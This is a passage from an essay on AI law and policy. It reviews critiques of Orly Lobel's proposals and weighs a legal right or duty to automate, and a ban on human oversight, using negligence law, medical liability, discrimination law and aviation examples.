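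The main reason to keep disclosure is that people cannot learn from experience how good a machine is if they do not know which advice came from it. Hiding the label might make people more willing to accept a system at first, but it would not produce the justified trust that Lobel wants.

### Who would benefit?

In *Dreams and Dystopia*, another response to the book, Bodie complains that Lobel concentrates on discrimination by race, sex and sexual orientation and leaves economic class "somewhat in the shadows". He contrasts her with researchers who study Amazon's surveillance of its workers or Uber's control of its drivers by algorithm. He notes that Lobel, who advises the online freelance marketplace Fiverr on policy, discusses the gender pay gap on the site but does not object to its treating workers as contractors. Vido makes the related point that the employer always seems to hold the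 data in the book's examples of workplace tools, such as software that searches staff messages for signs of misconduct.

Lobel's work on pay is a partial answer. She argues that pay gaps persist partly because employers know what everyone earns and workers do not. Workers can bargain with better information if a public agency collects salaries by race and sex, and if they compare their own on sites such as Glassdoor. More data weakens the employer's position here but strengthens it in Vido's example, so the effect of a right to data collection on inequality depends heavily on who gets access. Lobel accepts part of this in her reply, saying the law should require much wider access to data and to AI itself, as public goods. She answers Bodie's broader complaint by describing her values as social democratic and saying she left some choices open on purpose, because societies can reasonably disagree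 about them.

Lobel's preference for cooperation between government and industry raises another question about power. Chachko's *Public-Private AI Governance Partnerships*, also a response to the book, examines how technology companies work with security agencies against terrorism and foreign interference in elections. The companies can spot threats quickly on their own services, and governments have intelligence that the companies need. But much of the exchange is secret, and both sides often care more about stopping threats than about treating individual users fairly. When a platform's faulty program and a government's faulty blacklist reinforce each other, the person they wrongly single out may never find out why. Chachko still prefers formal partnerships to improvised ones, provided that outsiders can hold them to account. Lobel replies that governments could require particular moderation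 practices and need to keep markets competitive. Neither measure alone would open the secret exchanges to scrutiny.

Tamir and Kenneth, in *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A “Mature Position”*, raise an objection that better oversight would not resolve. As Lobel summarises it, they worry that societies using robots for care and teaching will become complacent and lose a chance to rethink care work and welfare. A companion robot may relieve some loneliness in a care home, for example, but also make it easier to put off hiring staff. Lobel says she takes the point seriously, but answers that refusing to use helpful tools is dangerous too, and that critics who don't take part leave a few people to shape the technology. Her answer is persuasive for a resident who is lonely now, but it does not show that the money and attention for larger reform will remain once the robots are in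 place.

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), who were not replying to Lobel, take a much darker view in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, and call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think this usually happens when AI works exactly as intended. If so, comparing AI with people one decision at a time will miss the damage. A benefits office might adopt a program that beats its caseworkers on every measure, and find ten years later that nobody there knows enough to tell when the program is wrong. But that possibility is far from enough to justify the phrase "death sentence". Institutions also lose public confidence when they are slow, inconsistent or short of staff, problems that Lobel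 thinks AI can reduce.

### What governments have adopted

Governments have taken up several of Lobel's tools since 2023, though nothing indicates that her article prompted them. The US Department of Defense held a bias bounty for language models in early 2024. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. Companies in a sandbox that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith escape administrative fines, although they remain liable for any harm they cause. If they are developing AI for a public interest such as health or energy, they may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions.

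The closest thing to data maximisation is the European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025. It will let researchers and companies apply to use health records from across the EU, in most cases from 2029. They will have to work inside secure systems, and may not use the records for advertising or to set someone's insurance terms. The regulation relies heavily on rules about how data is used, as Lobel recommends. But patients can opt out, so the datasets will be incomplete, and people who distrust the authorities may be the most likely to be missing.

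In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to remove barriers to using AI and to share data and code. For systems with a high impact on people's rights or safety, it also required testing before use, an assessment that includes the expected benefits, continued monitoring and human oversight. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended sandboxes and testbeds. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. The federal government now promotes AI in several of the ways Lobel proposed, while giving up one of the main legal reasons for collecting data on race and sex.

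## When could the law require someone to use AI?

Lobel argues that people should have a right to demand automation where it brings "better, safer, fairer, and more accurate outcomes", and that others should have a matching duty to automate. This goes further than funding, testing and promoting good AI systems, which leaves hospitals, employers and public agencies free to ignore them. She also restates the idea as a ban on keeping a human in the loop when human involvement would reduce the benefits of automation and introduce error and bias.

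### A right, a duty and a ban

To connect the right with the duty, Lobel cites the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who argued in 1917 that a right in the strict sense always implies a duty on someone else. If a patient has a right to a machine's reading of her scan, then somebody, presumably the hospital, has a duty to provide one.

The ban does not follow from the right, because people can usually waive their rights. A patient entitled to a machine's reading could still ask for a doctor's instead, and a ban would stop her. Lobel reports experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. The ban therefore needs its own justification, the most obvious being danger to others. A motorist who insists on steering endangers pedestrians, while the patient mostly risks her own health.

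The phrase "duty to automate" also covers two very different kinds of law. One would require a doctor to use an AI tool but leave the decision to her, and the other would take the decision away from her. Lobel moves between the two. As an example of an existing duty, she cites American states' requirement that doctors and pharmacists check databases and screening tools for signs of prescription drug misuse. The doctor still decides after checking. In the same footnote, Lobel cites law professor Jennifer Oliva's warning that such tools can exaggerate the risk posed by marginalised patients, which is a good reason to let the doctor disagree with them.

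In *Automation Rights*, a short essay for the University of Chicago Law Review Online, Lobel (2024) expands her comparison of people and machines to six points, including the rules on who is liable when something goes wrong. She also names tasks that governments should automate, such as making public documents searchable and clearing the criminal records of people who qualify. Clearing records is one of her best examples because eligibility often depends on fixed rules and many people who qualify never apply.

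But the essay's test is looser than the article's. The essay supports mandates where automation is the "safest or most consistent" way to reach an agreed goal. Consistency alone is a poor reason for a mandate, because a program that rejects every applicant is also consistent.

### Mandates that already exist

More legal frameworks mandate automation than Lobel suggests, although few of them involve modern AI. She writes that there are virtually none. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2018 that seals some criminal records automatically. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives several Australian examples. All new light vehicles there have needed automatic emergency braking since March 2025. Two courts state in their practice notes that they expect lawyers to use software for large document reviews. A regulator took action against the bank Westpac for lacking adequate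 automated systems to monitor transactions.

The United States issued its own braking rule in April 2024. It gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit nearly all new light vehicles with systems that brake for other vehicles and pedestrians. These systems step in when the driver doesn't brake hard enough, and the driver otherwise stays in control. An industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

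Aviation law goes further and sometimes prefers a machine's judgment to a person's. In July 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen, Germany. The collision-avoidance system on one told its crew to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, following their own system's instruction, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. As Blycha and colleagues note, international rules now give the system's instruction priority over the controller's, though a pilot still carries it out.

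In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that introducing highly automated driving may be "socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm. In the same guideline, it called a legal obligation to use fully automated transport ethically questionable if it made people submit to technological imperatives. The commission's position therefore supports Lobel more on introducing the technology than on requiring people to use it.

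### Orders from regulators

Lobel suggests three ways American law could create a duty to automate. In the first, a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require automation once an AI system proved safer for travellers or patients.

Lobel sees *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) as a serious obstacle. The Environmental Protection Agency had set carbon limits that would have shifted electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political significance. Under this "major questions doctrine", a general instruction to protect the public is not enough. Lobel fears that courts would apply this doctrine to a regulation requiring states to automate all their transport controls. In 2024, the Court made regulation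 harder again by telling judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

The doctrine matters most for sweeping orders based on old or vague laws. Congress specifically called for automatic emergency braking in its 2021 infrastructure law, so the braking rule is much less vulnerable to it. The FDA has a more basic problem because its governing statute bars it from interfering with doctors' choices among legally sold devices. It can keep a bad device off the market, but it would probably need a new law to order a doctor to use AI, however modest the order.

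### Negligence and the tugboats

Lobel's second route is negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care. She says little about how it would work. The classic American case on negligence and new technology is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the case to AI developers, arguing that once safety logs and risk assessments are available, developers have a duty to act on them. Lobel's argument would apply the same reasoning to people who could use AI and don't.

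Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, or *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability.

Suppose an AI tool costs $20 per patient and cuts the chance of a $500,000 harm by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $500 of expected harm per patient (0.001 × $500,000), which is 25 times its cost. It would cover its cost even if it prevented the harm in only one patient in 25,000.

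The price of the software is only part of the burden. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reports that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. False alarms also add to the burden. If the tool sends five in every 100 patients for unnecessary tests costing $2,000 each, that adds $100 per patient and brings the total to $120, still well below $500.

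The result is much less certain if nobody has tested the tool on local patients. Suppose, ignoring false alarms, that a hospital thinks the tool has a probability *q* of working as advertised. If it doesn't work as advertised, it raises the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points, because it misses things that the hospital's doctors would have caught. The expected benefit is then $500*q* − $500(1 − *q*), which exceeds the $20 cost only if *q* is above 52 per cent, so a hospital that thinks the chances are even has no duty to use the tool.

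But the hospital may well have a duty to find out whether the tool works. If a reliable test on old scans costs $50,000 and the hospital sees 10,000 patients, the test costs $5 per patient. It has a 50 per cent chance of showing that the tool works, in which case using the tool would be worth $480 per patient after paying for it. The test therefore has an expected value of $240 per patient. The same formula strongly favours testing the tool, even though it does not yet require the hospital to use it.

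Berz argues that the calculation "stalls" when a system is so opaque that nobody can estimate the risk to a particular patient. This objection is strong if the manufacturer hides what a doctor would need to know, but a local test can remove much of the uncertainty without examining the program's inner workings. It makes sense to give the hospital the duty to test, because a single doctor can rarely run such a study.

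### Would a court blame a doctor today?

American courts usually judge doctors by what their profession customarily does, so the tugboat case applies less directly to medicine. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington State's highest court held eye doctors liable for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient in her early thirties, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The decision was controversial, and few courts have followed it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that failing to use medical AI is "not yet negligent" because using it is not yet customary.

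English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, and whether that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Berz argues that a duty to use AI under this test requires more than better average accuracy. A regulator must have approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence must have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information about its data and limits. She would then expect doctors to use it or explain why not. A doctor could say that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

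This is a workable version of the weaker duty, but Berz also says that a claimant would have to show that the AI was better than this particular doctor for this particular patient, which she admits is rarely possible. Doctors who think they are better than the tool may be overconfident, a tendency Lobel emphasises. It seems fairer to ask them for some record of their results than to make the patient prove that the tool was better.

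Other writers expect the standard of care to change. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that failing to use high-performance AI could eventually be a breach of duty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly says that courts could criticise an unreasonable failure to use a validated tool, but that adopting a poorly validated one too early could also be negligent.

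Juries may push doctors towards AI before the profession does. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the NHS body that handles negligence claims has received its first cases in which AI may have been a factor, but these concern the use of AI, not a failure to use it.

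### Discrimination law

Lobel's third route is through Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. She quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the law demands the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment", and argues that if AI can now find and remove such barriers better than people can, employers need to use it.

Title VII contains a more specific basis for this argument than the passage she quotes. An employer can defend a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group by showing that the job requires it. The workers can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less discriminatory effect, and the employer refuses to adopt it. A well-tested hiring program could be that alternative. But the workers must first show that the existing practice has a disproportionate effect, so the rule creates no general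 duty to automate hiring. Enforcement would also depend mostly on private lawsuits, because federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact cases.

An employer that picks a program because it changes the racial make-up of those hired may face the opposite claim, that it took race into account. Lobel notes that scholars discuss this as affirmative action, which she says may be "the wrong term for the wrong question", but she does not say how the employer should defend itself.

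### What happens when people overrule AI

The case for removing people depends on whether their interventions do more harm than good. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of every 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects four of its ten mistakes. Assuming all mistakes are equally serious, her review improves the results only if she wrongly overturns fewer than four of the 90 correct decisions.

Lobel cites research in which people and AI deciding together did worse than the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found broader support for this in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, but considerably better than people without AI. The first result supports removing people from some decisions, while the second supports requiring people to use AI while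 leaving the decision to them.

Within these averages, adding a person tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to hurt on tasks where the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If that pattern still holds, human review now makes results worse on more tasks than it did then.

A 2025 study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development complicates that conclusion. Berz reports that it covered over 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 realistic cases, and that groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors. Mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate still, because the doctors and the systems made different mistakes. The researchers combined diagnoses made independently, so no doctor could overrule the AI. People can therefore contribute to a decision without being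 able to veto it, and a rule against humans in the loop would needlessly prohibit this.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

The law professor Aziz Huq partly agrees with Lobel. In a 2020 article he examined arguments for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and found that none justified a general right. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people it rates as having a 30 per cent risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq would also use this right to address due process, privacy and discrimination. His proposal lets people challenge a bad machine decision without forcing anyone to automate, so it avoids many of the difficulties with Lobel's duty, but it doesn't help someone who faces a bad human decision-maker.

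The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses the possible emergence of the opposite, a human right to a human decision-maker. A legislature could let people choose between a human and an AI, but it could not combine a right to a human decision-maker with Lobel's ban in the same kind of case.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whose 2023 article Lobel uses as evidence against human oversight, warn that combining people and machines can bring out the worst of both. Lobel complains that such critics have not drawn the stronger conclusion that people should sometimes be kept out. They have a good reason not to, because in their account correcting errors is only one of the purposes a person may serve. Other purposes include keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons, treating people with dignity, taking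 responsibility, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Evidence that a reviewer adds errors counts against using a person to correct them, but may be irrelevant to the other purposes. The three want lawmakers to specify what the person is for and give that person the means to do it.

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned of a different danger in 2019. Once AI diagnoses better than doctors, they argued, fear of lawsuits will push hospitals to rely on it and eventually to drop the doctors to save money. The profession would then lose the skills needed to check the machines and the independent diagnoses needed to train better ones. They proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

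Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. In a 2025 study in Poland, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the drop. Even if the AI more than makes up for the loss while it is running, a clinic that requires its use should plan for outages, for instance by having doctors regularly practise without it.

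Blycha and colleagues object to the weaker duty for a different reason. As tools improve, they argue, professional standards will oblige people to use them, but those people will remain answerable for results they can barely control. They argue this partly to support their own system for registering AI agents, but one can accept the problem without accepting that solution. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about regulation, which assumes that those responsible for an activity understand its risks and can control them. With autonomous AI, the companies that built and adapted the system have much of that knowledge and control.

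This objection can favour removing the person. A supervisor who cannot realistically intervene may be there mainly to take the blame, and making the operator or manufacturer liable would be more honest. Britain's self-driving law takes this approach by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. Similarly, in aviation, once a pilot departs from a controller's instruction in order to follow the collision-avoidance system, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft clear of others. Lobel includes liability among her six points of comparison, but any duty to automate would need to come with a rule of this kind.

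### Does autopilot support removing people?

Lobel's favourite precedent is a rule that lets aircraft fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they have accurate instruments and use autopilot. She calls it a long-established "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule. It does stop pilots from controlling altitude by hand in normal conditions, because doing so could endanger other aircraft, and danger to others is the best justification for a ban. But the pilots stay in the cockpit, set the altitude, watch the instruments and take over if the equipment fails. The rule therefore supports a duty to use automation under supervision far better than it supports removing people.

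She also says that the whole industry relies on autopilot in harsh weather. Some landings in thick fog require it, but pilots often land by hand in strong crosswinds because automatic landing systems have lower crosswind limits. One article Lobel cites for her claim is about pilots' worries that their hands-on flying skills are lacking, which is the problem Froomkin and his colleagues predicted for medicine.

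Aviation accidents provide evidence both for and against requiring people to defer to a machine. At Überlingen, people would have lived if one crew had followed the machine. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died. A rule that always favored the machine, or always favored the human, would have been wrong in one of these cases. Whether the machine should prevail depends on the system and on what happens when it fails.

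A complete ban on human involvement also fits poorly with Lobel's own complaint about "adopt or ban" thinking. There are many options between letting people overrule an AI freely and giving them no role. A hospital could require doctors to record why they overrode an AI, or to get a second opinion first. It could then compare the results and restrict overrides in the kinds of cases where they are usually wrong. The comparison would also provide the evidence needed to decide whether to remove people altogether.

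Lobel concedes that human involvement may have value apart from its effect on results, though she doesn't argue for or against this. She asks those who believe it to say so openly and to state how much inaccuracy, inequity or expense they would accept for it. California shows why that would help. In 2023 and 2024 its legislature passed bills requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Supporters defended the first bill both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. The governor vetoed both bills. Lobel thinks lawmakers should judge safety and job losses separately. In her view, a driver who adds nothing to safety might still be worth keeping for a time to protect a livelihood, but voters should know that this is the reason for keeping the driver.

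The same applies to hearings for welfare benefits. If human officials wrongly refused 30 claims in every 1,000 and a program wrongly refused 20, a government could still decide to keep the officials because people want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond. It would have to defend that choice to the ten extra people in every 1,000 who were wrongly refused benefits.
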